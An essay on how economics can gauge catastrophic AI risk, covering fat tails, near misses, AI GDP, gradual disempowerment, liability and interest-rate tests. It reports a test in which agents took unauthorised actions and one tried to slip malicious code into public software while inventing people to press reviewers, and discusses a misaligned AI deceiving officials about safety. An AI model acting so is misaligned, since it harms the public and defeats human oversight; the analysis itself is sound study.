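Two probability curves can be similar in the middle and still give very different chances of an extreme outcome. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 10°C or more is less than one in a million on the thin-tailed curve and 1.4%, or 20,000 times higher, on the fat-tailed one.

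Weitzman did not believe that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change, so in 2009 he removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption. He based the minimum on the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of current consumption. But he thought the survival of civilization should count for more than the sum of individual lives. He did not know how much more, and his result depends heavily on that number.

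### What the critics said

William Nordhaus, whose climate model is probably the best known in economics, thought an infinite value for avoiding ruin was unrealistic. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that might hit the Earth and that people could deflect for $10 trillion. By Weitzman's assumptions, they should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

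Nordhaus also tested whether economic disasters have fat enough tails for the theorem to hold. He collected output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. From this he concluded that the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much people dislike large losses, were at least 4. Weitzman usually uses 2, and Nordhaus thought 4 was higher than economists normally observe.

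His margin is smaller than it seems, because his own estimates for falls in output of more than 70% would lower the required risk aversion to about 3.4. That is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 given by the economist Robert Pindyck, though the estimates for these large falls rely partly on one country, Liberia. The test also uses past disasters, so it can't rule out a new kind with a fatter tail.

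Nordhaus's better argument is that scientists know more than they could learn from a sample of past outcomes. For example, he used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would not cause more than about 12°C of warming. A firm upper limit like this removes the infinity. AI researchers have no comparable record, so this argument is weaker for AI than for the climate.

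Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tails may be fat but puts an upper limit on the value of an extra dollar. He argues that this value should be very high, but not infinite, when people are close to starvation. With this limit, the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is finite, and in some of his examples a thin-tailed curve justifies more spending than a fat-tailed one. He adds that money spent preventing one catastrophe is unavailable for preventing others. If there were twelve, and people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each one taken alone, the total would be 120% of GDP. Pindyck still writes that a small but significant chance of a catastrophe can justify costly precautions, even without a fat tail.

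Weitzman replied that "infinity is a side show". His real concern was that the results depend on assumptions nobody can check. He gave a deliberately crude example, in which 10°C of warming means the death of humanity and has a 5% chance of happening. If Americans value a statistical life at about 200 years of income, each should be willing to pay 5% of that, or ten years of income, to avoid this risk. Weitzman says this calculation has many serious flaws. Different assumptions about the extreme cases would give a very different amount.

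Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that Weitzman's theorem does not justify unlimited spending. But neither shows that a finite estimate is reliable, and leaving out the extreme cases is also an assumption. Weitzman and Nordhaus both thought the problem might extend to AI. Weitzman lists "runaway rogue computers" among the possible global catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement".

### Near misses

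Analysts with no past disasters to study need other evidence. They can ask experts for estimates, or model the steps that would lead to a disaster, as some AI companies do. They can also study near misses, in which most of those steps occurred but something prevented the harm.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found and stopped the leak in about twenty minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there did not realise this for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The event at Davis-Besse had shown how such an accident could begin, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned of it. American nuclear regulators now estimate how close each serious event came to damaging a reactor core.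 Pilots can report close calls confidentially to a system run by NASA.

Simply counting near misses adds little. Suppose a type of machine has two near misses a year, and its last safeguard works all twenty times in a decade. Those twenty successes rule out only failure rates above 14% for the safeguard. At a 14% failure rate, two near misses a year mean a 26% yearly chance of disaster, the same upper limit we get from ten years without a disaster when we don't count near misses.

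Testing helps when engineers know what to test. If they identify the last safeguard against a particular sequence of events and test it 3,000 times without a failure, they can rule out failure rates above about 0.1%. The yearly risk from that sequence is then at most about 0.2%, but they would still know nothing about sequences they had not thought of.

A near miss occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the test 122 times, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world,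 so there was no economic loss to record.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but AI agents don't do this at that rate in ordinary use, because the filters are normally on and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not separate events. The incident is better evidence of what such agents can do and what stopped them. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might deceive the reviewer, so even a long record of successful reviews would be weak evidence that review will stop the next model.

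### Why counts of small incidents can mislead

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports, mostly from the press, of harm involving AI, including scams that use cloned voices, false arrests after faulty face matches, and crashes of self-driving cars. These incidents are common enough to count, and the counts can show where people are being hurt now, but they are a poor guide to the probability of a catastrophe.

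The number of reported AI harms depends on how many people use AI and how interested journalists are, so it can rise while AI becomes safer per user. Small and large harms may also have different causes. A thousand voice-cloning scams, for example, are almost no evidence of whether an AI system could help somebody make a biological weapon. Nordhaus found a similar mismatch when he compared 25 of the largest natural disasters since 1950 with the largest economic disasters. Only one of the natural disasters, in Iran, coincided with one of the largest economic disasters, and he thought the Iranian revolution was the more likely cause of the economic disaster.

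Even where minor incidents and disasters have the same causes, analysts have to guess how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. A database full of minor incidents doesn't remove the guesswork, because two curves can both fit those incidents and still give very different probabilities of a disaster. Weitzman's two curves for warming, for example, give nearly the same probabilities for ordinary outcomes, but their probabilities for extreme ones differ by a factor of 20,000.

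Fixing small problems can also make a large one more likely. Foresters who put out every small fire let dead wood build up, which can feed a much bigger fire later. If AI companies remove common mistakes from their systems, incidents will fall and customers will have good reason to trust the systems more. Customers may then stop checking the work and let AI agents run networks or move money without approval. A rare failure could then do far more damage than before, even after years of falling incident counts.

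## How AI danger can grow while output figures barely move

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on the economy, in which case growth figures would give no warning. His main concern was the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, even if it has not yet happened. More capable AI could both bring that moment closer and speed up growth, but each effect would come after a delay, and the delays could differ in length.

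Suppose that in 2030 companies invent AI that could automate much of the economy, but it takes eight years to spread through offices and factories. In 2032 they invent AI that could help a small group take over a government, and the group needs only a year to do so. The point of no return comes in 2033, five years before the faster growth in 2038. If the first AI spread in two years instead of eight, the growth would come first.

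### Routes to an early point of no return

Kokotajlo lists eight ways AI could become more dangerous without much effect on economic output. Several rest on the idea that speeding up the world economy is slow and expensive. Companies have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms, and the AI has to cost less than the workers it replaces. A system that costs $1 million a day to run would replace few workers, but a political faction might pay that much if the system were a brilliant strategist.

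If its developers' safety methods had failed, an AI with bad aims might only have to convince the right officials that the methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid, without openly seizing power. People could do similar damage using AI, for example if a company that dismissed the risks used its models to win the political argument. Persuasive AI might also make public debate so much worse that societies could no longer deal with the problem. Destruction may also be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo estimates that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but that none could noticeably speed up world growth.

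In his other scenarios, AI that could raise growth already exists but has not reached the wider economy. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems to themselves. Or AI might speed up AI research so much that, by the time one generation of tools affects GDP, researchers have built several more, including a dangerous one. In the extreme case, AI goes very quickly from being unable to do anything important to doing everything well.

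His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already very hard for other societies to change the outcome. World growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He cautions against relying heavily on this analogy, because other cases might fit as well or better.

### Why growth might come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects large economic effects before any point of no return. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that could take over the world, somebody will probably have built a slightly weaker one that is still very valuable. Companies would sell it, and growth would rise. He defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would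 be hard to overlook. He also thinks companies will develop and sell AI products much faster than they did earlier technologies, so the delay before growth rises would be short.

A related objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some of the useful ones should come first. Kokotajlo replies that world growth might not speed up until AI can automate about 30% of human tasks, and by then it could probably also do the few needed for a takeover. The 30% is a guess, and automating a smaller share would still show up in output figures. If AI cheaply took over a tenth of all work in five years, and the displaced workers found equally productive jobs, output per worker would grow about 2 percentage points a year faster.

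The dispute is partly about how long AI takes to spread and partly about whether dangerous skills arrive separately from profitable ones. Kokotajlo does not claim to settle it. He says the point of no return might come years after growth speeds up, and that this uncertainty is a reason not to use growth as the measure.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

AI research has sped up much more clearly than the economy has. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.4% in the third, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effects on productivity and jobs were still small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

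Some of that pickup may not reflect better technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that labour productivity rose about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, while a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder rose 0.07%.

Over roughly the same period, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic. Its main finding was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check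 much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The 80% is also disputed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. After accounting for this, he puts AI's own share below half.

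Even so, this is fairly good evidence for one step in Kokotajlo's argument, that AI can speed up AI research substantially while national output grows at an ordinary rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. That would leave very little time for AI to affect annual GDP figures first. But faster research is not a point of no return, and we can't tell from METR's finding whether the resulting models will be dangerous.

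The evidence on Kokotajlo's other routes is more mixed. METR's review covered unreleased models, so the companies have some technology that the public does not. But they have mostly not hoarded it. Carollo and colleagues found that AI developers' revenue had grown extremely fast and made up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. That looks more like Christiano's picture, in which weaker systems earn a lot of money before anyone builds the most dangerous ones.

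The opposition to a dangerous AI has also grown since 2020, when Kokotajlo described it as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". An AI that wanted to silence its critics would now have more people to silence than he imagined. Governments have institutes that test models, and even some developers want limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight.

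Nobody knows yet whether economic growth will reach something like 19% a year before people lose control of AI, which is what would settle the argument. Ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with either answer.

### How falling prices hide capability

Even after AI has spread through the economy, output figures may understate how much more it can do. Suppose a law firm spends $10,000 a year on AI that checks contracts. If the price of a given quality of checking falls by 94% and the firm's spending stays the same, it gets about 16 times as much checking. The checking is also an input, like a bakery's flour, so GDP rises only if the firm sells more or better legal work and statisticians notice the improvement.

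Statisticians adjust for price changes, but they weight each product by what people spend on it. If a product becomes almost free, it soon has almost no weight in measured growth, however much people use it. Statisticians are also cautious when they adjust for improvements in quality. Quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30% a year already count as extreme in official statistics, even for products such as computer chips.

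The 94% comes from Korinek and McKelvey (2026), *Measuring the AI Economy*, which estimates what the AI industry produces. They used the electricity consumption of American data centres to work out how many hours each type of chip had run, then multiplied those hours by rental prices. By this measure, the value of the computing power used for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. They had little information on how companies used this computing power, so they assumed that half went to running models for users and half to research and training.

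They then adjusted for quality. For models in use, the price per token (a fragment of a word) at a given level of benchmark performance fell by about 97% a year, a 35-fold improvement. But answers also got about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a finished answer fell by 94%, or about 16-fold. Spending grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the quantity of output from running models grew by 2.4 × 16, or about 39-fold. For training, they used an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. With that adjustment, training output grew about ninefold a year. Combining training with running models, AI production grew about 24-fold a year, or more than 2,000%.

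Their "AI GDP" takes this further. Korinek and McKelvey imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory is on an island that trades with the human economy. The island sells AI services, buys electricity and labour, and invests in new models. For 2025 the sum is $110 billion of training plus $164 billion of AI services, minus $23 billion of electricity and labour, which comes to about $251 billion. (The island also buys chips, but these count as both an import and an investment, so they cancel out.)

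| Year | Spending on AI computing ($ billion) | Computing power (millions of Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent) | AI GDP in current prices ($ billion) | AI GDP in 2023 prices ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 1.1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2024 | 90 | 3.4 | 102 | 1,132 |
| 2025 | 219 | 10.7 | 251 | 31,213 |

The $31 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. That is about the size of the whole American economy, but customers paid only a few hundred billion dollars for that output. They would have bought far less of it at 2023 prices.

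The result also depends heavily on treating benchmark scores as a measure of usefulness. If the price of useful work fell by half each year instead of 94%, output from running models would grow about fivefold a year, not 39-fold. That is still very fast, but it is a different picture. The calculation also assumes that AI companies' profit margins stayed stable and that the rental price of each type of chip did not change. Korinek and McKelvey are open about these weaknesses. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.)

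Korinek and McKelvey's figures for spending and computing power are more reliable than their quality-adjusted ones, and they already show the industry more than doubling every year. Korinek and McKelvey don't think that mismeasuring AI currently distorts GDP by much. As an upper bound, they estimate that real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every quality improvement had passed straight into final goods. Economists who looked for large hidden gains from computers and the internet found gains too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different because it may replace workers, whereas earlier technology could only raise output as fast as people could make use of it.

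### The part that does reach GDP

AI has so far affected GDP mainly through data centre construction. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that this construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment had by then risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. Rising share prices at AI companies also encouraged people to spend more, and the two effects together had raised GDP by about 0.6%.

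These figures come from simulations with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and leave out productivity gains from using AI. They are much lower than some popular claims. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports the same economist's calculation that, without data centres and related technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in early 2025. Simply removing the investment makes AI seem responsible for nearly all growth, which exaggerates its role because GDP already excludes the imported equipment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI's contribution to growth in 2025 was smaller after subtracting imports.

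A country can fill its data centres with powerful imported chips while adding almost nothing to its GDP. Improvements in methods are even harder to see, because they may involve no purchase at all. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and says that the computing power used in training is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. If researchers get twice as much from the same chips, next month's models may be much better even though investment is unchanged.

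Direct measures of capability can disagree too. Pretraining loss, one such measure, is how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before its developers teach it to solve problems and assist users. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but other measures of its models' abilities did not speed up nearly as much. Conversely, three successive Claude models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because the company had improved the later stage of training.

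### What the Takeoff Tracker includes

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Takeoff Tracker, which follows twelve indicators of "explosive" growth to detect when AI begins to change the growth figures. The lab fits a model to each indicator's history up to 2019, simulates what would have followed if the trend had gone flat after 2010, and compares recent data with the simulations. A value higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one higher than 80% to 95% of them counts as mild evidence.

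Seven of the twelve indicators are neutral, including growth in output and both measures of productivity. Electricity generation and two indicators of investment in computing give mild evidence. Two others give strong evidence: the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, and the share of business assets made up of software and research.

The two strong ratings are weaker than they sound. Both indicators were already rising before generative AI, and the lab compares them with a flat line from 2010, so a continuation of the old trend is enough for a strong rating. The lab chose this method because it thinks a persistent trend is also evidence. But this method can't show that AI caused the trend, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

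The tracker builds on six indicators that Nordhaus proposed in 2021, but it leaves out three. The lab found it too hard to measure how easily capital can replace labour, and it wasn't sure whether a takeoff would raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. It also lacks regular estimates of productivity gains that GDP misses, although it plans to add some. For warning about danger, the larger gap is that none of the twelve indicators measures risk. The lab prefers direct economic effects to earlier, more speculative signs. That is reasonable for studying growth, but if Kokotajlo is right, those effects could appear too late to serve as a warning.

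### Why measured capability is not measured risk

Better statistics on AI's abilities would fix only part of the problem. The same 94% price cut that lets the law firm do 16 times as much checking also lets a criminal gang make 16 times as many attempts to break into the computers of the firm's clients. The gang may fail if the clients have already used AI to repair their software. Korinek and McKelvey's index would rise by the same amount whether or not the clients had made those repairs.

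If a developer stops blocking requests for help with biological weapons and nothing else changes, revenue and AI GDP stay the same, and the model's benchmark scores could too. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what it tends to do when nobody is watching, and whether anyone can stop it. If safeguards improved enough, risk could fall even in a year when an index of AI production grew 24-fold.

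Korinek and McKelvey want governments to see how quickly AI might erode wage tax revenue or upset inflation forecasts, and they suggest separate "satellite" accounts for AI alongside GDP. They don't present their figures as a measure of risk. A finance minister with those accounts would know much more about how powerful the industry was becoming, but would need other evidence to judge whether it was safe.

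### When output rises and human control falls

In the cases so far, the economic effects of AI come late or are hard to see. It is also possible that AI raises output a great deal, in full view of statisticians, while people gradually lose control of their society. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Nobody has to launch a coup, and no AI has to plot against anyone. In outline:

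1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests reasonably well at present, but not automatically.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because nothing works without them. Companies need staff, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate.
3. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will need people less, and refusing to cooperate will lose much of its force.
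4. Competition pushes them in this direction. A company that keeps slower and more expensive human managers loses business to one that does not, even if both would rather keep them.
5. Losses of influence in one area lead to losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers may use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media may make voters less likely to object.
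6. Eventually people can no longer steer events or command enough resources to look after themselves. If they can't reverse this, it is an existential catastrophe, even though it happened slowly.

Measured output could rise at every step. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and workers receive 60% of it, or $600 billion. AI then triples output, and the workers' share falls to 25%, or $750 billion. GDP has tripled and total wages are up by a quarter, so a government that judged its policy by either figure would think it was succeeding. But companies now depend much less on workers, and a strike would do much less damage.

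Oil-rich countries give a rough idea of what might happen if people lose their economic importance. A government that lives on oil revenue does not need a healthy, educated population to fund itself, and some such governments treat their people badly. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that people can keep political power after losing economic importance, at least if they secure their rights in time.

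One objection is that people would still own the machines, so shareholders could appoint directors and customers could refuse to buy what they did not want. This helps people who own shares or have other income, but many have little besides their wages. Even shareholders depend on courts and police to enforce their ownership, and the argument is that people might lose control of those too.

Others object that AI systems that did what their users wanted would prevent most of the harm, because people could ask them to watch for a loss of influence, explain complicated decisions and help voters organise. I find this the hardest objection to answer, but it depends on whether the systems serve everyone or mainly the companies and governments that run them. An AI that perfectly obeys a company will help it replace its staff. Competition could also still push everybody towards an outcome nobody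 wants, though the same AI might help them negotiate a way out.

Machines have replaced human work for more than two centuries, and people in industrial countries have mostly become richer and gained more political rights. Workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. Korinek and McKelvey's point about replacement applies here too, because few such jobs may remain if AI and robots can eventually do nearly all work. That has not happened, and Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects on jobs so far. The argument is therefore about where present trends might lead, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that outcome is.

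### Possible signs of lost control

Labour's share of national income is an obvious measure to watch, and governments already publish it. If it fell quickly while AI took over more work, that would be evidence for the third step of the argument. But the share also falls for other reasons, and it was already falling before generative AI. A fall would also matter less in a country where everyone owned a good part of the capital. A stable share isn't necessarily reassuring either, because a bank might keep its loan managers on full salaries while they approve hundreds of AI decisions a day without reading them.

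The share of government revenue from wage taxes would show more directly how much a state depends on its workers. But it has the same weakness, since it measures people's bargaining power and not whether they are using it.

Some measures track decisions instead of money. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. The company has published figures for its own operations and plans to let outside evaluators check them. Similar figures for banks, courts and government departments would come closer to measuring human control than anything in the national accounts. To be useful, they would have to record how often human reviewers changed or stopped wrong decisions, because a reviewer may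 be paid to sign every decision without exercising any control over it.

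## Whether markets and insurers price catastrophic AI risk

GDP and revenue measure what people have already made or sold, but share prices depend on what investors expect. An investor who thinks an AI company might cause a disaster should pay less for its shares. So share prices may already reflect the danger, and a high price may mean that investors are not very worried.

This argument is reasonable for harm that the company would have to pay for in full, but poor for harm that costs far more than the company is worth, even if every investor estimates the danger correctly.

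### Limited liability

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm to everyone else is $5 billion. But because of limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. Even if investors price this risk accurately, the company's value falls by at most 0.1%, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day.

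Now suppose that $1 billion of extra testing would halve the risk. The tests would save the public $2.5 billion on average but save the shareholders only $0.25 billion, so a company that cared only about its shareholders would skip them.

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court says it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible bill for $100,000 the same as one for $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

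The choice of legal rule can reduce the problem. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took too little care. Suppose the tests cost $0.4 billion instead of $1 billion, and the law counts them as adequate care. The company would skip them under strict liability, because they still save shareholders only $0.25 billion, but would run them under negligence, because they save shareholders the full $0.5 billion. This works only if courts can tell what adequate care is, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

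Even without the threat of lawsuits, developers have reason to be careful, because a serious accident could ruin their reputation and bring harsh regulation. But Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of that damage. Trout adds that developers are racing for market share and might expect the government to rescue them.

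Many shareholders own small stakes in many companies through index funds, so they would bear part of a $5 trillion loss. But that risk should lower the price of their other shares, not the AI company's.

### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Courts and shareholders would still exist after a $5 trillion disaster, but human extinction would leave nobody to sue or compensate. Trout (2024) calls this "an extreme judgment-proof problem" in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

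An insurance policy against extinction would be useless to the buyer, who would not be alive to collect. The seller would never have to pay a claim, so the premium would not reflect the risk.

A betting market has the same defect. A contract that pays $1 in 2040 only if humanity has survived should cost as much as a perfectly safe bond that pays $1 in 2040, because neither payout is worth anything if everyone is dead. Dividing one price by the other would therefore imply a 100% chance of survival, whatever traders believed. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) prove more generally, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, that the ratio between the prices of any two assets paying out on the same date carries no information about the chance that payouts will have become worthless by then.

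Someone who expects extinction can still bet that other investors will come to expect it too, by selling long-term bonds short, which pays off if their prices fall. The bet is worthwhile only if those investors change their minds early enough to leave time to spend the profit. Otherwise, the short seller will have paid for the trade and gained nothing. So even people who are sure of their forecast have limited reason to push prices towards it.

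The people with the most to lose from extinction mostly don't exist yet. As Leigh notes in his Australian Treasury lecture, future people cannot bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay us to protect them. If a precaution were worth $100 to each of 8 billion living people and each of 80 billion future people, its total value would be $8.8 trillion, but a market could collect at most $800 billion, all of it from the living. It would probably collect far less, because survival is a public good and people benefit whether or not they pay. Governments are similarly tempted to let other countries pay.

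Someone who gives future people no moral weight would not count this as a market failure. They should still worry about limited liability, because it keeps harm to people alive today out of market prices.

### The interest-rate test

Markets do put a price on having money now instead of later, and that price should depend on whether people expect to be alive. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, proposed using interest rates to find out what investors believe about AI, first in a forum post and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The test relies on a standard rule:

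r = ρ + δ + θg

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting expected inflation.
- ρ (rho) is pure time preference, the extra return people want simply for waiting.
- δ (delta) is the hazard rate of extinction.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- θ (theta) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, it loses half its value when consumption doubles.

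Chow and colleagues fold δ into ρ and write 1/σ for θ, but the rule is the same.

Suppose you expect to consume twice as much next year. If θ is 1, a dollar next year is worth half as much to you as a dollar now, so you would lend $100 only if you got back at least $200. If most people feel this way, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so interest rates rise.

Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead next year. You would want about $111 back for your $100, to make up for the chance that repayment is worthless. Here too, people save less and interest rates rise. The test therefore can't distinguish an economic boom from extinction, but a low rate should be evidence against both.

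The table sets ρ at 1% and θ at 1, which are the values Chow and colleagues use for a rough calculation.

| What investors expect | δ | g | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth and no extinction risk | 0% | 1% | 2.0% |
| A 5% chance of extinction within 30 years | 0.17% | 1% | 2.2% |
| A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years | 2.3% | 1% | 4.3% |
| Explosive growth | 0% | 30% | 31.0% |

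If markets expected explosive growth, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. A 5% chance of extinction would add less than 0.2 percentage points to rates, which often move by more than that within a few weeks. The test is therefore much better at detecting a belief in explosive growth than a belief in a risk of extinction that most people would consider horrifying.

Fear of a catastrophe that people survive has the opposite effect on interest rates. Investors who fear being alive but poor after a collapse want safe savings, and their demand for government bonds lowers the interest rate on them. General uncertainty about future consumption also lowers it. Investors who feared both extinction and a survivable collapse might therefore leave the rate roughly unchanged.

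### What interest rates have done

Chow and colleagues first checked whether interest rates follow expected growth. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, because the yields on these bonds show the real interest rate directly. They also used professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their long-run growth forecasts by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average.

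Expected growth and interest rates are related, but only loosely. In most of these comparisons, changes in expected growth explained less than a tenth of the variation in rates, which also depend on ageing populations, central banks and foreign savings. Chow and colleagues argue that growth of 30% would outweigh these other influences. That is probably right, but the same argument doesn't work for a small annual risk of catastrophe.

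The evidence on death is less direct. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But they concern individual deaths, and people who expect their children to outlive them may still save for them. Studies of whether fear of nuclear war affected saving during the Cold War had mixed results.

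Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when the three economists first proposed the test, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. By 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin thought the rise since the pandemic was probably due to central banks fighting inflation, though he said AI companies' heavy borrowing was probably adding to it. He took the figure as evidence that investors did not expect growth of 30%, or even 10%, any time soon, but said an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

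The figure provides very little evidence about extinction risk. If ρ is 1.25%, θ is 1 and expected growth is 1.5%, the rule gives 2.75% with no extinction risk. If ρ is 1%, θ is 0.5 and expected growth is the same, the rule gives 2.75% only if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, which amounts to a 26% chance within 30 years. Both sets of numbers are plausible, and nobody can observe ρ or θ directly.

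### Interest rates around new AI models

One way to separate investors' expectations from their patience is to look at changes in interest rates. Patience does not change overnight, so if rates jump when a company releases a new model, the release may have changed what investors expect. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

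Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If the release dates were unrelated to interest rates, movements this large over 15 trading days on either side would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Over 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

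This is the opposite of what the simple rule predicts for news that brings either explosive growth or extinction closer. Taken literally, the result means that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added up the effects that Andrews and Farboodi had originally estimated for 2023 and 2024, and found that they implied a drop of 3 percentage points in that yearly chance. Investors would have had to start out thinking the chance was at least 3% a year, which is hard to believe.

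Björkegren then extended the list to 47 models, of which 24 were closed and 23 were "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and modify them. Interest rates fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release but rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero.

The evidence that this reflects fear of extinction is weak. Some researchers consider open models more dangerous because users can remove the safeguards, but Björkegren found no clear difference between strong and weak models, or between releases that brought forward forecasts of general AI and those that did not. Both distinctions should probably matter if investors were reacting to the danger. He also warns that the sample is small and that companies may release open and closed models at systematically different times.

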